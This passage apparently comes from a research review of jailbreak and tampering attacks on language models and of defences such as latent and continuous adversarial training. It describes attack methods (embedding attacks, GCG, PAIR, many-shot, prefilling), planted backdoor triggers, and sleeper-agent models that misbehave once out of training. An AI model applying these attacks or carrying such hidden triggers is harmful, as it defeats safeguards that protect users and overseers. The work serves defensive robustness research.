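The predictions were even weaker for a different test of hazardous knowledge, the institute's own biology evaluation. Results on that evaluation had a correlation of 0.64 with WMDP-Bio scores. After Che and colleagues removed the part that WMDP-Bio scores could explain, tampering results were only weakly related to the rest, again except for pruning and benign fine-tuning. A tampering attack that shows what a model knows on one set of questions may not show much about what it knows on another.

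They then repeated the study for jailbreaks, using nine existing variants of the same Llama model. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth, included for contrast, had been trained to comply with anything. With only nine models, they found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of text attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best text attack on every model except the uncensored one, which had few refusals left to remove.

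Success on the tampering attacks correlated well with success on Cascade, a proprietary attack from Haize Labs that works over several messages. The most telling result is that the tampering attacks, which all tested the model with a single message, usually did no better than Cascade. They were meant to be the extreme test, yet Cascade needs only the access that any user has. Casper's claim in his talk that fine-tuning is at least as good as any other way of bringing out a harmful capability fits the biology results better than this result.

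### When every defence fails

The embedding attack in the biology study did not always succeed, because it had a distance limit and the same change had to work for every question. An attacker who can tailor the change to each request does far better. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) describe a defence called LIRA, which trains a model to represent harmful requests internally the way it represents requests it refuses. To put an upper limit on what attackers could achieve, they used an attack that adjusts the embeddings of each harmful request until the model is likely to begin a chosen harmful answer.

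Without further restrictions, this attack succeeded essentially every time against every defence tested, including the paper's own. The altered embeddings had almost the same length and direction as the originals.

An embedding attack strong enough to break every model can't rank their defences, even if it gives a valid upper bound on the success rate of real jailbreaks. Suppose real jailbreaks succeed against three models 2%, 20% and 60% of the time, and the embedding attack succeeds against all three every time. The test then shows only that each real rate is at most 100%, which is true of any success rate. The same thing happened in malware detection when the attack was allowed so many feature vectors that they included those of benign files.

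Easley and Farquhar therefore weakened the attacker in two ways. They varied the share of each embedding's numbers that the attacker could change, from 1/32 to all of them. They set gradient components below a small threshold to zero, so that the attacker couldn't make very fine adjustments. They found this threshold essential for telling the defences apart.

They compared the result with PEZ, a realizable attack that also searches with gradients but rounds to real tokens at each step. PEZ could add 60 tokens to a request and try several times per request. The table gives attack success rates for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and Llama 3.1 8B when the attacker controls the whole embedding, subject to the threshold. Gradient difference trains a model away from harmful answers while preserving its other answers. AdLIRA trains like LIRA but adds a simulated attacker inside the model.

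| Defence | Gemma, embedding attack | Gemma, PEZ | Llama, embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 95.3% | 57.1% | 93.8% |
| Gradient difference | 93.9% | 44.5% | 57.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% | 65.6% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 19.0% | 40.6% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% | 28.1% |

On Gemma, the restricted embedding attack succeeded more often than PEZ against all five versions, by 38 to 72 percentage points. It also ranked the versions in the same order, but the top three are within two points of one another, so their order could easily be due to chance. The restriction had reduced the saturation without removing it. An evaluator who ran only the embedding attack would conclude that circuit breakers did almost nothing for Gemma, but they cut the success rate of attacks using real tokens from 57.1% to 22.2%.

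### Was the restriction principled?

Easley and Farquhar justify the restriction in terms of information. An attacker who picks one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 controls about 16 bits, while one who can set thousands of numbers to fine precision controls far more. Limiting how many numbers the attacker can set, and how precisely, reduces the total. This is a reasonable way to think about attack strength because it applies to both text and vectors.

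But the number of bits an attacker controls doesn't determine which vectors they can reach. An attacker who controls 1/32 of Gemma's embedding can change 112 of its 3,584 numbers. Two different tokens generally differ in nearly all 3,584, so this attacker can't turn one token into another. The inputs they can reach therefore include essentially no real prompt except the original, even though they may control more bits than any prompt of that length would give. PEZ also adds 60 tokens to the request, which even an attacker who controls every number can't do. So the embedding attack was not a true over-approximation, even where it succeeded more often.

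The threshold is harder to justify because it applies to the gradient, whose size depends on the model under test. If a defence makes the model's output respond only weakly to small changes, many gradient components will fall below the threshold and the attack will stall, even if a successful change lies nearby. Biggio and colleagues had a similar problem when their search got stuck where neural networks' scores were flat. Easley and Farquhar don't show that this happened to LIRA, but it is risky to compare defences using a restriction that depends on the defence.

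They point out that the threshold for Gemma, 0.000002, is far smaller than the typical gaps between the embeddings of real tokens, which are at least 0.025 for 99% of the pairs they sampled. However, a gradient measures how steeply the loss changes and a gap measures distance, so the comparison doesn't establish a natural scale for the threshold. They used a threshold five times as high for a smaller Gemma model. Embedding attacks succeeded against circuit breakers 52.3% of the time on the small model and 93.7% of the time on the large one, and we can't tell how much of that difference comes from the threshold.

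A distance limit would have been a more obvious choice, but Easley and Farquhar rejected it because successful attacks already stayed so close to the originals that they saw little room for adjustment. This reason doesn't seem decisive. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.999, the change would be about 4.5% of the embedding's length, so a tester could set limits of 4%, 2% and 1% to see which defences fail first.

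Easley and Farquhar's more fundamental objection is that distance between activations need not track behaviour. In models they had altered to contain a hidden trigger, completely different responses had activations with a cosine similarity above 0.99, while identical harmful responses in different contexts could have a cosine similarity near 0 or −1. This shows that such a mismatch is possible, but they had trained the models partly to produce it, and distance may track behaviour better in ordinary models.

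The evidence that LIRA helps doesn't rest on the threshold alone, because AdLIRA also cut the success rate of PEZ, which used real tokens, to 1.5%. Easley and Farquhar reported results at several strengths, which addresses saturation better than any single setting. AdLIRA resisted an attacker who controlled the whole embedding better than the other defences resisted one who controlled 1/32 of it. Testers can measure fine-tuning attacks on a similar scale by counting the training steps needed to undo a defence. To connect either scale to real risk, they would still have to check it against prompts, preferably on models not used to choose the settings.

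No such calibration is needed for an attacker who holds the weights. They can ignore any threshold and change the whole embedding, so the relevant result is the unrestricted one, in which essentially every attack succeeded. They can also retrain the model, and Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that LIRA doesn't prevent misuse by an attacker who can do that.

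## Adversarial training on hidden activations

Developers can train a model to resist direct changes to its activations. Most research on this kind of training aims to protect the model from ordinary inputs that cause bad behaviour but that nobody found before release.

### Inputs that testers cannot write

Ordinary adversarial training fixes only the failures that someone can trigger during training. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses Paul Christiano's example of a failure that nobody could trigger. RSA-2048 is a very large number whose two prime factors nobody has found. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those factors. Even testers who knew this rule couldn't write an input that makes the model misbehave. If someone eventually publishes the factors, the deployed model will misbehave on inputs that contain them.

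Testing on more ordinary inputs doesn't solve the problem. Hubinger considers a model that has behaved acceptably in $n$ training steps and has the same chance of acceptable behaviour at every step, in training and in use. If every value of that chance was equally plausible at the outset, the probability of at least one unacceptable act in $m$ steps of use is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million clean training steps, this is 0.1% for a thousand steps of use but 50% for a million. These figures assume that training and use look the same to the model. That assumption fails for the RSA-2048 rule and would also fail for a rule that takes effect in 2030.

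Christiano's solution makes the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a bad input instead of writing one. An example is "an input that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048". Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input. Training then penalises the model if it would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description. Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful both count as acceptable, so the model only has to avoid a narrow class of bad behaviour.

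Hubinger also takes into account how likely each situation is. For a description $α$, an input $x$ that the model might meet in use, and a model $M$, the penalty is

$$P(x\text{ fits }\alpha)\;\cdot\;P(M\text{ behaves unacceptably on }x \mid x\text{ fits }\alpha)$$

If one input in a thousand fits the description and the model misbehaves on nine in ten of those, the penalty is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. This is the probability that an input both fits the description and causes bad behaviour. If both probability estimates are accurate, the penalty never exceeds the total probability of bad behaviour, and it equals that total when the description covers every bad input.

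### What the argument assumes

The idea applies to internal states as well as to descriptions, since an activation can also stand in for an input that nobody can write. In both cases the argument relies on three premises:

- Coverage: every input that causes bad behaviour has a stand-in that the adversary can find.
- Judgement: someone can tell whether the model behaves acceptably on a stand-in.
- Feasibility: a useful model can behave acceptably on all of them.

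An adversary that proposes descriptions of inputs can easily cover every input on which the model fails. Hubinger allows the description "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably", which covers them all but leaves all the difficulty to whoever estimates the probabilities. An adversary that proposes activations can represent any input exactly, using the activations that input produces. But it usually searches only within a fixed distance of the activations of training prompts, so it may miss the activations of many inputs.

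Suppose one hidden unit has the value 0 on ordinary prompts and 1 when the prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048, and the model misbehaves when the unit exceeds 0.5. An adversary who can raise the unit by 0.6 finds the failure without knowing the factors, but one limited to 0.4 doesn't. Training against the stronger adversary might delete the rule, or it might only raise the threshold to 0.7, in which case the model passes the test but still fails on a prompt containing the factors. If the model checks the factors in layers above the one under attack, the attacked layer has no such unit, and the adversary may need to construct activations that encode the factors.

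Judging a model's behaviour is hard when inputs are only described, because someone has to predict what the model would do on inputs that nobody can produce. Hubinger gives this job to a human who can consult the model, but this is circular, since a misaligned model would be helping to judge its own behaviour. One of his remedies is to use an earlier, trusted version of the model to check later ones, and to retrain from just before any bad behaviour appeared. He concludes that the approach depends on tools for understanding a model's internal workings.

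A tester can run the rest of the network on changed activations and read the answer, but it is hard to know what answer would be right. If a change moves the activations for a question about bread close to those for a question about explosives, a helpful reply may no longer be the correct target. The malware vectors whose labels had become wrong had the same problem. It matters less when the original prompt is already a harmful request, because refusing remains a sensible target for nearby states.

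Adversarial training becomes infeasible if the adversary has too much freedom. Christiano would therefore rule out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", since no model could pass. Hubinger instead relies on the probability estimate to give such descriptions little weight. He thinks the most critical condition is that there is a competitive model that an overseer can verify is acceptable. When the adversary perturbs activations, developers limit its freedom by setting a radius, and they have to run experiments to find out whether a model stays useful at that radius.

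### How latent adversarial training works

Developers can apply this idea to activations with standard gradient methods. Researchers call this latent adversarial training, and Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) is an early post under that name. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) credit all three writers' posts and test the method on image and language models. They say they don't expect an attacker to have access to the activations, but they attack activations in training to prepare the model for unknown problems with its inputs.

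Their language-model experiments change the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose a layer and run the prompt $x$ through the network up to that layer, which gives activations $h(x)$.
2. Search by projected gradient descent for a change $δ$, no longer than ε, that makes the rest of the network do as badly as possible.
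3. Keep $δ$ in place and update the model's weights to make the correct answer more likely.

With $g$ for the layers above the chosen one, and $y$ for the correct answer, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This is the min-max objective of ordinary adversarial training, except that the adversary perturbs a hidden layer's activations instead of the input. This version is untargeted because any departure from the correct answer counts as a success for the adversary.

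Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted version. Their adversary has a specific bad answer $\tilde y_i$, such as instructions for a crime, and searches for the change that makes it most likely:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

In training against jailbreaks, the adversary changes the model's hidden activations to make a harmful answer more likely and a refusal less likely. The model then trains to do the reverse while those changes remain in place. It also trains separately on harmless conversations, with no change to the activations, so that it stays useful. Sheshadri and colleagues change only the activations at the prompt's tokens because the adversary and the model are training towards different answers.

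The targeted version requires specifying the kind of behaviour to prevent, but not the inputs that cause it. The untargeted version requires neither, but it gives the search less guidance. In a direct comparison on jailbreaks, the untargeted version damaged general ability less. It was about as robust as the targeted version or slightly worse under most attacks, and much worse under two.

### Choosing a layer and a radius

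Nobody has a principled way to choose the layer or the distance limit. Casper and colleagues tried different layers, looking for good results on both ordinary and adversarial inputs, and chose a fairly early layer in transformers, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results from changing activations at several layers at once, each with its own distance limit. They settled on four evenly spaced layers and tried a range of limits. For one unlearning method, they changed the activations just before the layer that the method edits.

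Choosing which layer to perturb based on results may weaken the claim that the method protects against unforeseen failures. If Casper and colleagues compared candidate layers using the same attacks as in the final test, those attacks were not fully unforeseen. A developer facing an unknown attack couldn't choose the layer that way. The researchers acknowledge that the method is sensitive to the choice of layer and that the size of a change to the activations is hard to interpret.

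A fixed distance is also a larger change, relative to normal variation, in some directions than in others. If activations typically vary by about 10 units along one direction and 0.1 along another, a ball of radius 1 covers a tenth of the normal variation in the first and ten times the normal variation in the second. The ball leaves out states that ordinary text produces and includes others far outside anything text produces.

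Sheshadri and colleagues tried to correct for this by rescaling the activations so that they varied equally in every direction before applying the limit. In an experiment on making a model forget the Harry Potter books, this harmed the model's general ability less but also weakened the forgetting. Casper and colleagues tried a simpler rescaling and found no clear difference. They also clip each changed activation to the range of values in the current batch to keep the search away from irrelevant states, but a clipped state can still combine values in a way that no prompt would produce.

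Casper and colleagues consider it an advantage that some hidden states don't come from any real input, because the search can then trigger a failure without finding text that would cause it.

Like a ball around a prompt's embeddings, a ball around its hidden activations leaves out some states that real attackers can reach, for example by surrounding a request with hundreds of example conversations. Only experiments can show whether robustness within the ball carries over to such prompts.

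### Tests on unforeseen attacks

Casper and colleagues first planted backdoors, behaviours that stay dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. They then continued training on clean data with either the worst change to a hidden layer, the worst change to the input, or random changes to the hidden layer. For language models, they applied the input changes to token embeddings, so both worst-case attacks were feature-space attacks. They varied the radius and saved several versions of each model, then looked for the best trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness.

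Their largest gains were on images. They fine-tuned an image classifier and tested it with 18 kinds of attack that it had not trained on. They compared methods by the area under the curve of best trade-offs. Hidden-layer training improved this area by 68% more than input training, both for the unfamiliar attacks and for removing backdoors triggered by an artificial patch. The difference was 1.5% for backdoors triggered by a naturally occurring object. Most versions trained on input changes became more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks.

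The gains on text were much smaller. The researchers trained a DeBERTa classifier to recognise descriptions of people being injured and tested it on misleading human-written examples. Hidden-layer training outperformed embedding training by 1.1% on those examples and 1.0% on backdoors. It gave the best balanced trade-offs, but the other methods sometimes did better at the extremes.

For text generation, they trained Llama 2 on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, with eight backdoors, and then on desirable text alone. Hidden-layer training removed the backdoors better with one of the two datasets they used, and embedding training did so with the other, although the backdoors were the same. With some settings, all three kinds of training made a backdoor stronger.

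These results suggest the method is worth trying, but they don't show that it dependably removes unknown failures. The comparison may also favour the method, because the researchers pooled hidden-layer results from two ways of measuring distance, which probably gave it more chances at a good trade-off. Casper and colleagues report that it was less predictable than embedding or input training and took more effort to configure, and they didn't test jailbreaks.

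### Tests on jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues tested jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They started with refusal training, which makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely on a set of harmful requests, and added attacks on the embeddings and four hidden layers. The table gives results for Llama 3. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request. Prefilling supplies the first words of the answer. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with example conversations and adds a string found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The last two columns give the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

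| Llama 3 version | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Many-shot | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 63.9% | 100% |
| Refusal training with embedding and hidden-layer attacks | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.3% | 99.8% |

The many-shot result is the most relevant to the upper-bound argument, since robustness carried over to prompts outside the set of changes the model trained against. It probably carried over because the training affected how the model handles harmful requests in general, though Sheshadri and colleagues say their results don't yet confirm this explanation.

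It is less clear how much of the improvement came from attacking the hidden layers. The Llama 3 experiment had no version with only the embedding attack. On Llama 2, refusal training with the embedding attack alone had already cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0%, leaving little room for improvement. Adding the hidden-layer attack gave the best average robustness but lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, from 0.622 to 0.586. The released model scored 0.633.

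The Llama 2 experiment also included R2D2, a defence that trains on real text attacks found by GCG. GCG succeeded against R2D2 0.7% of the time, the lowest rate for any version, but PAIR succeeded 6.5% of the time. PDF detectors hardened on one real attack had a similar weakness. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. So training on attacks that no user could carry out gave broader protection than training on a single real attack.

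The success rates depend heavily on the grader. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automatic grader and estimate that, in some cases, most of the answers it marked as successful attacks were not. A second grader counted even more attacks as successful, giving PAIR a 54% success rate against the released Llama 3, compared with 8.9% under the first. The two graders ranked the defences in broadly the same order. The researchers also manually jailbroke their own Llama 3 model with a message from a supposed student asking about the history of Molotov cocktails and how people make them.

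The model doesn't seem to have simply learned to refuse more, since Llama 2 still answered 96.2% of harmless requests, down slightly from 97.6%. GPT-4 wrote these requests in the style of the harmful ones, which makes them a reasonable test of over-refusal. But the researchers detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, so an evasive or unhelpful reply could count as an answer. The drop in MMLU on Llama 3 was a bigger drawback.

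### Tests on backdoors

The backdoor experiments come closest to the problem that motivated Christiano and Hubinger, because the trainer doesn't know the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues used five 7-billion-parameter models from a public competition, whose organisers had trained each to give harmful answers when a secret phrase appeared. The researchers tried to remove the behaviour with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers, and then with DPO plus targeted attacks on four hidden layers.

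A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The table gives average scores for three of the five.

| Trigger | Original, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and hidden-layer attacks, with trigger | DPO and hidden-layer attacks, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

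DPO alone did little against most of the backdoors, and adding the hidden-layer attacks helped in every case. This is good evidence for the coverage premise, since the adversary found useful stand-ins for a trigger it wasn't given. But the trigger still lowered the safety score, by almost four points for ILoveAppleJuice, so the backdoor was weaker but probably not gone.

The paper reports that general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point in most cases. In its table, one model's MMLU score fell further, from 46.4% to 44.1%, when the researchers also trained with approximate guesses at the triggers.

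The evidence from Sheshadri and colleagues does not establish their suggestion that their method solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models with backdoors that survive safety training. They knew that the hidden behaviour was giving harmful answers, and they had a dataset of harmful text to steer the adversary. A developer who suspects a hidden behaviour may not know what it is. Casper and colleagues worked without knowing the hidden behaviour and had mixed results. The two studies also used different models and backdoors, so the targeted search may not be the only reason their results differed.

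These backdoors came from training on a fixed phrase. Neither study tested the kind of model that concerned Hubinger, one that deliberately looks for signs that it is no longer in training. Imitating a trigger that depends on several facts spread over a long conversation might also require a larger change to the activations, or a change in a different place.

### Tests on forgetting

In a third set of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make models forget particular knowledge. The adversary changes hidden activations to bring the knowledge back, and the model trains to withhold it anyway. They first used this to strengthen an existing method for forgetting the Harry Potter books. In one test, which gave the model a plot summary as a reminder, familiarity with the books on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.575 for the original Llama 2, 0.116 after ordinary forgetting and 0.039 with the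 hidden-layer attacks. MMLU accuracy fell from 45.6% to 43.9%.

They also tried to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter model. Adding hidden-layer attacks improved both unlearning methods they tried, one based on gradient ascent and the other on RMU. To test whether the knowledge was gone, they retrained the models on two examples for up to 20 steps. This recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost score when unlearning had not included hidden-layer attacks, and 59.9% when it had.

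That improvement is modest and partly uncertain. After retraining, the RMU model scored 50.3% on biology, and the version trained against hidden-layer attacks scored 43.0%. The standard errors over three runs were 5.8 and 7.4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The gradient-ascent model recovered all its biology knowledge, scoring 63.0% compared with the original model's 62.5%, while the version trained against hidden-layer attacks recovered to 55.4%.

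In a later comparison on Llama 3 with stronger fine-tuning attacks, Che and colleagues found that hidden-layer training barely changed how much knowledge RMU models recovered. Stephen Casper worked on all three studies, so the comparison isn't a fully independent replication. The two findings are compatible if the training delays recovery under a very small attack but makes little difference under a longer one.

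### Where the method stands

More recent results from a different research group, Easley and Farquhar, offer some support for latent adversarial training. Their LIRA defence resisted real-token attacks on Gemma much better when it was trained against a simulated attacker inside the model. Because the comparison was between two versions of LIRA, it is stronger evidence for adding such an attacker to LIRA than for latent adversarial training in general.

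The evidence is therefore stronger for using the method alongside other defences than for using it alone. Both 2024 studies used language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading chatbots. Sheshadri and colleagues' six jailbreak tests put each request in a single prompt, so an obvious next test for models hardened this way is a multi-message attack such as Cascade.

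## Adversarial training on token embeddings

Training on hidden activations requires choosing which layers to perturb. A simpler version, continuous adversarial training, perturbs only the token embeddings. The goal is to protect a model from adversarial text prompts without searching for them during training.

### The cost of training on real prompts

A defender who trains on jailbreaks has to keep finding new ones as the model changes. One way is to use gradients to search for extra tokens, as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) does. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fastest attacks of this kind take about one GPU-minute per example. Its training set has 19,157 examples, so attacking each one once would take one GPU about 13 days.

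Another way to generate attacks is PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. Chen and colleagues trained with a version of it that made 240 attempts per example, about 4.6 million in all. By running many attempts in parallel, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model in 18 hours on 16 GPUs, but they needed commercial models to write and score the attacks.

Training on embeddings takes far less time. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, report training times of 13 to 17 minutes for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The comparison is rough because the studies had different data and goals.

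### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues introduced two algorithms for this in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). The first, also called CAT, works like targeted latent adversarial training but attacks the embeddings. For a harmful request $x$ with embeddings $E(x)$, a harmful answer $y^-$ and a safe answer $y^+$, the attack moves each token's embedding by at most ε:

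$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\log p_\theta\big(y^-\mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every token at once, so the search needs only a few passes. The algorithm then keeps $δ^*$ in place and updates the model's weights to reduce

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log p_\theta\big(y^-\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)-\log p_\theta\big(y^+\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)\Big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

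A model that refused every request would do well on the first expectation, so the second protects usefulness by rewarding good answers to ordinary requests. The weight $α$ sets the balance between them. The first expectation has no minimum, because the model can always make the harmful answer less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore ignore further gains once a loss passes a threshold.

The second algorithm, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model under attack with the original model, $p_0$, on the unaltered request:

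$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)},\qquad \text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The quantity $e^h$ is the factor by which training has raised the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one. If $β$ is 0.25, the target for $h$ is 2, so the odds under attack should be about 7.4 times the original model's odds without an attack. The loss increases if $h$ goes beyond the target, so training doesn't keep pushing the model further from the original.

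The 2024 results persuaded many researchers that the approach worked. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, by Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), credits Xhonneux and colleagues with considerably better robustness to text attacks for orders of magnitude less computation. Later tests of the original models broadly support this. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) ran four kinds of text attack on the released CAT version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. The attacks succeeded 5.0% of the time on average, compared with 85.6% for Zephyr without CAT. Under GCG, the rate fell less, from 77.5% to 15%. The CAT model still answered 97.5% of simple harmless requests, and its general knowledge score dropped from 59.1% to 56.0%.

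### Why embeddings that match no text might protect against text

The containment condition fails here, as it does when testers use embedding attacks in place of prompts, so the upper-bound argument doesn't explain the results. Fu and Wang offer what they call the first theoretical analysis of why the training still works.

The analysis replaces the language model with a linear transformer, a simplified network whose attention layer has no non-linear function, and replaces conversation with a small prediction task. Each prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x_q$. The examples follow a hidden rule, $y = w\cdot x$, with a new $w$ for every prompt. The model must use them to predict the query's $y$ value. An embedding matrix $W$ turns each $x_i$ into $Wx_i$.

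During training, the attacker moves the embedding of every example by up to ε. During testing, the attacker can't touch the embeddings. It changes the last $M$ examples themselves, each by up to ρ, which stands in for a jailbreak that adds a string to the end of a request. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's error under the second attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

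The $σ_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $σ_{\min}$ is the smallest. The training radius ε appears only in the denominator, so the bound on error shrinks as ε grows, and training against attacks in embedding space provably helps against attacks on inputs.

The proof assumes that the inputs and the hidden rules come from normal distributions, the weights start from a particular symmetric pattern, and the embedding space has no more dimensions than the input. Training also minimises a simpler upper bound on the adversarial loss, because the adversarial loss itself has no convenient solution.

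The one-dimensional case shows what the training does. Suppose $W$ is a single number σ, the inputs have variance 1, and there are many examples. The solution that Fu and Wang derive then predicts approximately

$$\hat y\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2}\;w\,x_q$$

With σ = 1, a model trained without attacks gives the right answer. Training with ε = 1 reduces its output to half the right answer, and training with ε = 3 reduces it to a tenth. The effect of any change an attacker makes to the examples shrinks by the same factor. The model becomes robust by relying less on its context, and with a very large ε it would always answer zero. The bound still looks good for such a model because the $O(1)$ term is large enough to cover its error. The theory therefore gives little information about how useful the model remains.

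In this setting the embedding attack can also contain the real one. A change of size ρ to an input moves its embedding by at most $σ_{\max}ρ$, where $σ_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. If ε is at least that large, the training attacker can do everything the test attacker can, and the ordinary upper-bound argument applies. In a language model, however, replacing a token moves its embedding the whole distance to another vocabulary entry, and adding a sentence creates new embeddings. A ball wide enough to contain every replacement would also contain harmless requests of the same length, which the model should not refuse.

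The bound also treats $W$ as given, although training can change it. If ε and every singular value of $W$ doubled, the fraction would stay the same and the larger radius would bring no benefit. The theory also doesn't model harmful answers, refusals or rewritten requests. Fu and Wang argue that it closely parallels real models, since a language model also computes its embeddings with a matrix. That is a reason to test the theory's predictions on real models, but it doesn't show that the same mechanism operates in them.

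### Testing a prediction of the theory

The bound is lowest when no singular value is very large or very small. With ε = 0.5, the fraction $\sum_iσ_i^4/(σ_{\min}^4+ε^4)$ is about 1.9 for an embedding matrix with singular values 1 and 1, and 208 for one with singular values 1.9 and 0.1. Fu and Wang therefore add to CAT's loss a penalty that grows as the singular values spread out from their mean, and call the result ER-CAT.

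They trained six models both ways and attacked them with 100 harmful requests. Four of the six attacks search for a string of tokens to add, and the other two, including PAIR, rewrite the request. The table gives the average success rate of the six attacks and the share of ordinary requests on which a judge preferred the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Attack success, untrained | CAT | ER-CAT | Answers preferred, untrained | CAT | ER-CAT |
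|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Training on embeddings reduced the average success of text attacks on every model, which is good evidence that the protection extends to attacks users can carry out. It also made every model worse at ordinary requests, even though part of the loss was meant to prevent this. Mistral's answers won 91% of comparisons before the training and 16% after it.

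The evidence for ER-CAT is mixed. Compared with CAT, it made Llama 2 and Qwen more robust with little change in usefulness, and it kept Vicuna and Mistral more useful but somewhat less robust. Llama 3 was both less robust and less useful, a result Fu and Wang leave out of their summary. They gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, and the lower weight alone could explain why Vicuna and Mistral stayed more useful. Varying the strength of the new penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 produced no clear trend. Fu and Wang suggest that the optimiser cancels much of the penalty's effect.

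The main experiments kept ε at 0.05, so they don't test the theory's central prediction, that a larger radius gives more robustness.

### Attacks that embedding training misses

Hu and colleagues point out that a model trained against elaborate attacks may still comply with a harmful request that is translated into a rare language or put in the past tense. They attribute this to how adversarial training approximates the risk it is meant to reduce, which is the average, over all the prompts people might send, of the worst loss near each one. Embedding attacks are good at finding the worst loss near a prompt, but training averages over only a small fixed set of prompts, and a past-tense version of a request may not be near any of them.

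One remedy is to add real text attacks to the training. MixAT combines embedding perturbations with text attacks such as paraphrased requests, and Zhang and colleagues describe its running time as comparable to that of CAT and CAPO. Their own four attacks had an average success rate of 1.25% on Zephyr and 3.1% on Llama 3 after MixAT training.

Hu and colleagues generate the missing prompts instead, in a method they call distributional adversarial training (DAT). A diffusion language model learns to fill in any part of a text from the rest, so it can start from a harmful answer and write a request that would lead to it. For each harmful behaviour in their training set, they generated 1,000 requests and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were defending, which gave 1,600 prompts. They then ran embedding attacks on those prompts, as in CAT. To keep the model useful, they penalised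 departures from the original model's answers to ordinary requests.

The evaluation covers Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful behaviours from a separate benchmark. Best-of-N tries 1,000 scrambled versions of a request, and the diffusion attack uses 1,024 generated prompts. A behaviour counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered.

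| Version of Llama 3 | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion attack | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Hidden-layer attacks | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
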